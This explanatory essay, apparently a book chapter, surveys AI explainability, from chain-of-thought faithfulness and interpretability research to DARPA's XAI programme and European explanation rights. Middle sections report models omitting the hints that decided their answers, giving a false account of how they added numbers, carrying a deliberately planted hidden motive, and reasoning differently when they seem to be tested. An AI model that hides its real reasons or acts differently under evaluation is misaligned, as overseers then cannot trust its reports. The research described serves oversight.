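*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Miller found that people's explanations also leave out most causes, and we don't call them false for that reason. If a model was almost equally likely to give either of two answers and a hint decided between them, the chemistry in its reasoning may also have contributed.

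This is a good reason not to treat 25% as the share of reasoning that is true, but it doesn't make the omission harmless. If a loan officer learned that a model had approved an application because of a note saying "the manager wants this one approved," an accurate paragraph about the applicant's income would not satisfy them. Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without planted hints.

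Users who see only the final answer learn much less about why the model gave it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), in more than half of the cases where the model had followed the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer did not. In 11.8% of cases, neither mentioned it. In *Lie to Me*, the gap between reasoning and answers was largest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning contained words about the hint in 93% of cases and whose answers never did.

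Young describes this as models suppressing what they have recognised. Models may instead omit it because answers are short and developers train models to make them useful, and a user who asks a chemistry question has not asked how the model reached its answer. Either way, the person a decision affects usually reads only the answer, which is less informative than the reasoning, while the developer can read both.

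### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Hints test whether a model's reasoning leaves something out, but not whether the reasoning contributed to the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes or rewording them, then letting the model finish. If the answer stayed the same without the reasoning, they took this as a sign that the model had written the reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

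How much the models' answers depended on their reasoning varied a great deal from task to task, and also with model size. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the answers depended more on the reasoning as models grew to 13 billion parameters, then less as they grew further. This could be a problem for anyone who wants both the most capable model and a faithful explanation.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether the test measures faithfulness at all. A large model can multiply 6 by 7 without writing anything down, so deleting its working doesn't change the answer. The test then marks the working as unfaithful, even if it describes the calculation correctly. A weaker model that needs the working will appear more faithful only because it is worse at arithmetic. The test is therefore informative when the answer changes, since the reasoning must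 have affected it, but an unchanged answer has several possible explanations.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers could settle some of these questions by looking at the model's computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

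The difficulty is that a single unit inside a language model usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so its activity has no clear meaning. The method therefore builds a substitute that people can read more easily:

1. Train a replacement for part of each layer. It has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once, and it learns to reproduce what the original part computes.
2. Look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
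3. Run one prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the output. Add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from the original model.
4. Discard the weak connections and group similar features, which leaves a diagram of the main steps.
5. Return to the original model, turn a group of features up or down, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

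In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, though it may also have used a memorised shortcut.

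For 36 + 59, the diagram showed two parallel routes. One added something near 36 to something near 60 to get a rough estimate of 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced this longer prompt too and found the same features as before. The model had described the method schools teach, not the one it had used.

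Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its sums are correct, whatever method it uses to get them. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe how people add.

The schoolbook account is a good justification, and a user can check the sum with it. But it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know where the model is likely to fail. An engineer who believed it would look for errors in sums that need a carry, when a rough estimate that was too far off could make the answer wrong by ten in any sum.

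Explanations that a model gives after answering can be accurate. In another case, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked the model which one other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances" and explained that her symptoms suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. This ordinary medical explanation happened to match how the model reached its answer. The diagram showed that features for pre-eclampsia had been active before the model wrote the word, and when the researchers suppressed them, its most likely answer became loss of appetite, which fits a different disease.

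Nobody can estimate from these cases how often a model's account is right, because Lindsey and colleagues published their successes, and the tracing method gave them a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, a diagram covers a small part of the computation. The addition example still proves that a confident, sensible and correct-looking account can be false, which is reason enough not to take such accounts on trust.

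### Teaching a model to describe itself

If models explain badly because they learned from human explanations, one remedy is to train them on accurate explanations of themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with three kinds of question:

- What sort of text activates this internal feature?
- How would the output change if this piece of internal activity were different?
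- How would the answer change if this part of the prompt were missing?

The hint experiments addressed the last question. Researchers can find a reference answer to each of the three with existing methods, for example by deleting the hint and running the model again. Li and colleagues trained a model on tens of thousands of these answers, then tested it on new questions.

After training, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, described features it had not seen in the training examples. Its descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for how well they matched the reference descriptions, compared with 40.1 without the training. Reusing the description of the most similar training example scored 58.5, so the model had done more than memorize the examples. A language model did the scoring, and its judgments agreed with people's about 81% of the time.

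The descriptions were weaker for kinds of internal activity that training had not covered. Li and colleagues tested these descriptions by using each one to predict when the activity would occur. For complete internal states, predictions from the trained model's descriptions had a correlation of about 0.50 with the real activity, compared with 0.43 for the untrained copy. For the difference between two states, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.21.

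Li and colleagues also tested whether a model explains itself better than other models can. Qwen3-8B, a different model of about the same size, scored 70.3 on Llama's features, and a Llama model almost nine times larger scored 74.1 at best. The target's own copy did modestly better than both, but two close relatives of the target did no worse than the copy, scoring 77.0 and 77.1. The advantage seems to come from having internals similar to the target's.

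Training had changed the model that gave the explanations, but the model it described was the original, so strictly speaking it was not explaining itself. This hardly matters to an engineer, who can keep both and question the trained copy about the original. But training a system in use to explain its own decisions might also change how it makes them.

For many decisions, it is simpler to change an input and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended for ordinary models. A bank can do this with a postcode to find out whether it affected a decision. Trained descriptions are more promising when nobody knows which of many possible changes to test.

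### Turning internal states into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that needs no reference answers. It starts with a long list of numbers from the middle of a model, which represents the model's internal state at one word of a text. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a few paragraphs of English, and another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

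The score is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt states) / (average squared distance of the real states from their mean)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average state, and 1 is perfect. The copies began at 0.3 to 0.4, after practice at summarising text, and training raised their scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. So the paragraphs capture much of what is in the numbers, but a fair amount is still missing.

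A high score doesn't guarantee that every sentence in a description is true. In one test, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. In others, the description of a text about a historical dynasty named a king the text never mentioned. Training probably allows such errors because naming the wrong king of the right dynasty still helps the other copy rebuild roughly the right state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and are suspicious of single claims.

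They also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the description of its state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's state. When they added it strongly enough, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

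The method has already helped engineers find a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian or another language to people who had written in English. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model switched. That led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the reply. Like the map of the copyright tag in the horse photographs, the descriptions were useful because they gave people a possible cause to check.

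*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports a harder test. Researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors had to find the motive without seeing the training data. Those with the new descriptions succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, and those with other tools less than 3%. This is a large improvement from a low base, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the model had been built to have one motive to find.

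The descriptions are also relevant to the old worry that a system might behave well because it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the time the descriptions contained signs that it was treating the situation as a test, although its own text never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model "believed", but the low figure for real conversations suggests that the method doesn't find such signs everywhere.

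The method generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every internal state it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical to use on every word of a long conversation.

Jack Lindsey has found that a model can sometimes report a concept that researchers inserted into its internal activity without telling it. Karvonen and colleagues train "activation oracles", models that answer questions about another model's internal states. Both approaches are closer to interpretability than to an explanation for a customer, since they require access to the model's internals and someone able to judge the result.

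### What incomplete reasoning is still good for

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning can be worthwhile for safety even if the reasoning leaves things out. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, but point out that the same is true of every other known way of overseeing AI. They recommend reading chains of thought alongside other methods. OpenAI similarly says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that looking for misbehaviour in the reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at actions and final answers.

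The argument depends on a weaker standard than full faithfulness. The model's reasoning has to give an overseer a better chance of noticing when something is wrong, even if it isn't a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

What she can infer depends on what she finds. If the reasoning mentions an improper hint, she has good grounds to investigate. If it doesn't, she has learned something only if the model usually mentions hints. Let h be the chance, before she reads anything, that a hint decided the answer, and r the rate at which the model acknowledges such hints. Assuming the reasoning never blames a hint that had no effect, the chance that a hint decided the answer when the reasoning is silent is

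h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)]

If there is a 50% chance that a model used a hint, and its explanation doesn't mention one, that chance falls only to 43% for a model that acknowledges the hints it uses 25% of the time. It falls to 9% for a model that acknowledges them 90% of the time. An overseer therefore needs to know how often a model acknowledges hints to judge whether its silence is poor or fairly strong evidence of good behaviour.

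A model's explanations are more likely to reveal a repeated behavior than a single instance of it. If a model follows 20 hints and acknowledges each with a probability of 25%, it has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of mentioning at least one, assuming the cases are independent. At the 2% rate that Anthropic found after training rewarded the use of hints, the chance is only about a third. The cases probably aren't independent, since a model that omits one kind of hint tends to omit it again. Still, a developer who reads thousands of chains of thought can find problems that a customer who reads only one would miss.

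Chains of thought should also be most informative on hard problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, some of its reasoning has to be in those steps. A simple decision, such as whether an income is above a threshold, needs no written steps, so whatever the model writes about it may play no part in the decision. Chains of thought may therefore be less useful for explaining routine refusals.

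This advantage may not last. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from indirect measures that chains of thought will become less useful for oversight as models become more intelligent.

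Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output, so that someone reading the reasoning can better predict what the model will do next. The training made the reasoning more informative in three models whose chains of thought had deteriorated. In models without that problem, it also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

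A model's written reasoning can let a reader predict its output without explaining it. For example, a reader who sees "so I will refuse the loan" can predict the refusal, but the reasoning may omit that the applicant's postcode influenced the decision.

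## Who else asked for explanations, and for what reasons?

The US military, European lawmakers and AI safety funders have paid for or demanded explanations since 2015, but for different people. The military wanted its analysts and operators to know when to rely on a system. European law gives an explanation to the person affected by a decision, so that she can contest it. Safety funders now mostly support interpretability, which helps researchers find out what a model is doing. None of them was mainly pursuing Veloso's goal of letting people question a machine so that they could correct it.

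### What the Pentagon wanted

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began planning a programme on explainable AI in 2015. It published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, in August 2016. DARPA argued that early AI programs could list the steps of their reasoning, but cost too much to build and worked badly in the real world. Trained models worked much better but gave far less explanation of their decisions. DARPA expected this lack of explanation to limit the models' value to the armed forces, which wanted more autonomous systems.

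The explanations were for an "end user" who depends on a system's output. One of DARPA's examples was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a program has flagged some activity for investigation. Another was an operator testing a new autonomous system, who must decide how to use it on later missions. Neither explanation is for the people a decision is about, such as the drivers when a program flags two trucks being loaded.

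DARPA's programme manager, David Gunning, presented the plan to possible applicants the next day, in slides also called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He listed six questions that users have about an AI system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct an error. Veloso cared most about the last question, but DARPA treated it as optional. The slides add "perhaps" to the aim of showing users how to correct mistakes, and list correctability as "extra credit" in the evaluation.

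The military reason is even clearer in a budget document. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) argues that developers, users and senior leaders will not feel confident enough to deploy AI systems that cannot explain themselves. This reason overlaps with safety, because a commander who knows when a drone is likely to fail can avoid using it in those conditions. But a programme could also meet this standard by giving people unwarranted confidence in a system. DARPA's call guarded against that by asking for explanations that let users "appropriately trust" a system, which includes knowing when not to trust it.

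DARPA also started a separate programme, Assured Autonomy, with a budget almost as large as that of the explanation programme. DARPA's 2018 budget document describes it as an outgrowth of the work on explanation. It aimed to guarantee the safety of systems that learn, through mathematical verification, simulation and monitors that detect when conditions have drifted from the training data. This was much closer than the explanation programme to the 2015 safety priorities and to Dietterich's project on unfamiliar situations. So DARPA did not expect explanations to establish that a system was safe.

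### How much did DARPA spend?

DARPA spent far more on explanation than the Future of Life Institute did. Gunning told applicants to expect eight to twelve teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. Even at the low end, three months of one team's work would have cost as much as Veloso's whole grant.

DARPA put $11.1 million into the programme in the 2017 fiscal year. The later budget document lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020.

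| Funding for explanation | Amount | Multiple of Veloso's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Veloso's project, 2015 | $200,000 | 1 |
| Oregon State's team, four years | $6.5 million | 33 |
| Charles River Analytics' team, four years | nearly $8 million | about 40 |
| DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2019 | $47.4 million | 237 |
| The same, with the 2020 request | $73.4 million | 367 |

The programme continued into 2021, so the last row does not cover all of it, and the amounts requested may differ from what was spent. Even so, the contract that Charles River Analytics led was larger than all 37 grants in the Institute's first round combined.

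### A model, an interface and a test with people

DARPA asked each team to build both an explainable model and an explanation interface, which presents the model's reasons to the user through pictures, text or dialogue. It expected every team to include specialists in machine learning and in human-computer interaction, because it thought a breakthrough was more likely if they worked on the same system.

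The call described three ways to get an explainable model, and its examples are all familiar:

- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that it learns features people can understand. DARPA cited Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of what the layers of a network respond to.
- **Interpretable models** are readable from the start, like the rule lists for predicting strokes.
- **Model induction** treats the model as a black box and infers a simpler one from its behaviour, as LIME does.

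DARPA's example for the interface was EluciDebug, the program that let people correct a message sorter by editing its word weights. DARPA wanted something similar for much more complicated models.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the teams that started work in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, five for data analysis, three for autonomous systems and three for both. The test cases of the team at Carnegie Mellon, Veloso's university, included mobile service robots, and the team generated descriptions of a system's behaviour from its logs, much as her project had. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the teams' work.

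The evaluator's plan was to have people do a task under four conditions:

1. with the new system, but no explanations
2. with the new system and its explanations
3. with the new system and only part of each explanation
4. with the best ordinary system, which couldn't explain itself

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. The fourth condition is there because an explainable system might be less accurate, so people could do worse overall even with good explanations. Many experiments leave this comparison out.

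The evaluator would measure users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. Dietterich had suggested similar measures in 2016. None of these measures directly tests whether an explanation is faithful. Someone who can predict a system's behaviour from its explanations has probably learned something true about it, but that is only indirect evidence. DARPA's call also suggested that teams might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, which could produce justifications rather than faithful explanations.

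### Oregon State and the strategy game

Oregon State University received $6.5 million over four years for a team of eight computer science professors. The Future of Life Institute's later page lists the same total for all 37 of its first grants. Alan Fern, who had spoken about explaining uncertainty at the Berkeley workshop in 2016, led the team. He gave trust as the reason for the work, because he thought nobody would use such systems for critical tasks without it.

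Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) wanted a user to be able to say in what circumstances she would let an AI agent play for her. They used real-time strategy games, in which players manage resources and fight at the same time. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* describes the three attempts it took them to reach that goal.

In the first study, 124 people watched an agent choose which of four areas its tank would attack. One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps of what the agent was attending to, a third saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both. Before each of 14 decisions, people predicted what the agent would do. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote down how they thought the agent worked.

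Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with none. Predictions varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. The team concluded that no single explanation was clearly best.

Dodge and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because it did not represent the game coherently, so they built an agent that planned ahead in a version of StarCraft II. It used trained models to predict what would follow from each possible move, and arranged the predictions in a branching tree. The tree is a complete record of how the agent compared its options, so it is faithful in the way MYCIN's rules were. It doesn't explain why the trained models made those predictions. The full tree is also too big for anyone to read, so users saw part of it and could explore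 further.

They compared this agent with one that did not look ahead, using 22 students who knew such games but not AI. The 11 who saw the tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the other 11 made 20. The students who saw the tree also reported more flaws, but the counts were small, at nine and four.

The third attempt changed what people did with the explanation. The US Army developed the "after-action review" in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from an exercise, and the team adapted it for AI. A user first writes what she thinks should happen in the next few rounds. She then watches the rounds and describes what happened. After studying the explanation, she says why the agent acted as it did and writes what she would change.

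To test this, the team asked experienced players to find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some had the review questions. Those with the questions filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. A larger share of their reports was also correct, and they found significantly more of the ten flaws, which suggests the questions did more than prompt them to write more.

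This is one of the better results for explanation as a safety tool, because the users were looking for faults in a system before relying on it. It also shows how much work that takes. Every group in the study received explanations, so the improvement it measured came from the questions. Dodge and colleagues came to see explanation as a kind of teaching, where providing the right material is only the first step. A commander might well review a drone this way before a mission, but a bank's customer will not do the same for the bank's model.

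### What DARPA learned by 2021

By the end of the programme, about 12,700 people had taken part in its experiments. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the tasks, and the other 10,800 worked alone, mostly online. Matt Turek, who took over as manager in 2019, listed the main lessons in his 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*:

- People prefer systems that explain their decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them.
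- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
- Letting people give a system advice raises their trust more than explanations alone.

The second and fourth lessons fit the experiments with mazes and apartment prices. The third is harder to reconcile with other studies, in which people given explanations often accepted wrong advice more readily. DARPA's teams may have chosen tasks where errors were easier to see. Turek was summarising his own programme and gave no effect sizes, so the pooled studies by outside researchers are a better guide to the average effect.

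Some of the programme's most useful results did not involve ordinary users. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a trigger that causes wrong answers. People using the tool did better than the automatic detectors of 2020. A Berkeley method called guided zoom checked whether the evidence behind a classification resembled the evidence the network had relied on in training. It corrected some of the network's mistakes, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Here a technique developed for explanation improved accuracy, although DARPA had begun by assuming an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability.

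A project by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare shows how easily the measures can give different results. Its system explained a diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar X-rays from its training data. The radiologists became better at predicting the system's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. That is a success if the aim is to understand the system, but the patient needs a correct diagnosis.

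The largest disappointment was in psychology. DARPA had hoped for a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, and still promised one in its 2019 budget document. The psychology team usefully described how people come to understand a system, but a predictive model was too ambitious. Developers therefore still have no reliable substitute for testing explanations on people.

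DARPA also dropped its plan to test every system on common problems. The teams worked on too many different tasks, from driving to medical images, so the evaluator scored the quality of each team's experiments instead. This probably improved the experiments, but DARPA had no direct comparison of the methods after four years of work.

### From explainability to interpretability in US plans

The civilian side of the US government connected explanation with safety more directly than DARPA did. In October 2016, the White House's National Science and Technology Council published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The fourth of its seven strategies, on the safety and security of AI systems, had a heading for explainability and transparency, alongside verification, protection from attack and long-term safety. The Future of Life Institute's priorities,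 less than two years earlier, had no heading for explanation. The plan's main example was a doctor who needs reasons to justify a diagnosis. Its third strategy, on ethics and law, called for research on fairness and accountability.

By July 2025 the emphasis had changed. *America's AI Action Plan*, from the Trump administration, recommends investment in interpretability, control and robustness. It says that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that this is an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It proposes another research programme led by DARPA, with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

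Military officials still want explanations for nearly the same reason as in 2016, to get systems predictable enough to use. But they now look to breakthroughs in understanding the models, whereas the first DARPA programme focused on the user and the interface.

### A right to an explanation in Europe

European law focuses on the person affected by a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A recital in its introductory text, which guides interpretation but is not binding, also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached.

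Scholars disagreed about what the regulation required. In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the binding text required companies only to describe in general how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information about a system's logic is hardly meaningful if it doesn't help a person understand and challenge her own case.

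The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk. The court ruled that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation. If it claims the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

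The words "actually applied" rule out a respectable justification unrelated to the score. The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, so, like the advice to save $14,000, it can be true when it is given but useless two years later.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness. It applies even if a person makes the final decision. Whoever uses the system has to explain the role it played and the main elements of the decision.

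Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal leaves Article 86's date unchanged but would delay the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Without those rules, it is unclear what an applicant could claim under Article 86.

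None of this requires a system to be safe. The law is meant to help applicants contest decisions, and US credit law has had a similar aim since the 1970s, with no connection to AI safety.

### Where safety money goes now

Safety funders have largely moved from explanations for users to interpretability for researchers. In early 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy, which had picked out Veloso's project in 2015, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. One group of areas, called model transparency, included monitoring a model's internal activity, finding the features a model represents, and designing more transparent models. The results were meant for researchers and the people overseeing AI systems, not people affected by a decision.

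*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the same period, helps explain this choice. Specialists rated 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" was the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25.

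| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

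All five concern what a system can do or is doing. Six of the top ten were ways to improve tests of dangerous abilities. Research on how a model works internally, such as tracing its mechanisms or drawing out knowledge that does not show in its outputs, did badly because the experts did not think $10 million over two years would be enough to make much progress, though they rated the research as highly important.

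The exact order means little, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and most areas in the table received ratings from just three or four of them. The scores for monitoring agents are more reliable because each is based on nine ratings.

The definition of harm probably matters more than the ranking. One wrongly refused loan does far less harm than 100 deaths, and even thousands of such refusals might not reach $10 billion. By that standard, an explanation for a loan applicant counts for almost nothing, however much it matters to her. An explanation for the user of a powerful system could count, but not if the system might be deceiving her. An AI agent may also take thousands of steps with nobody there to ask why. Both problems favour tools that let a specialist or another program check the system without relying on its own account of what it did.

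Interpretability research is therefore easier to justify to a safety funder than user explanations, but the survey suggests that small grants are the wrong way to fund it. The experts judged $10 million too small, though it is fifty times what Veloso received. O'Brien and colleagues think this research probably needs larger programmes that last for years.
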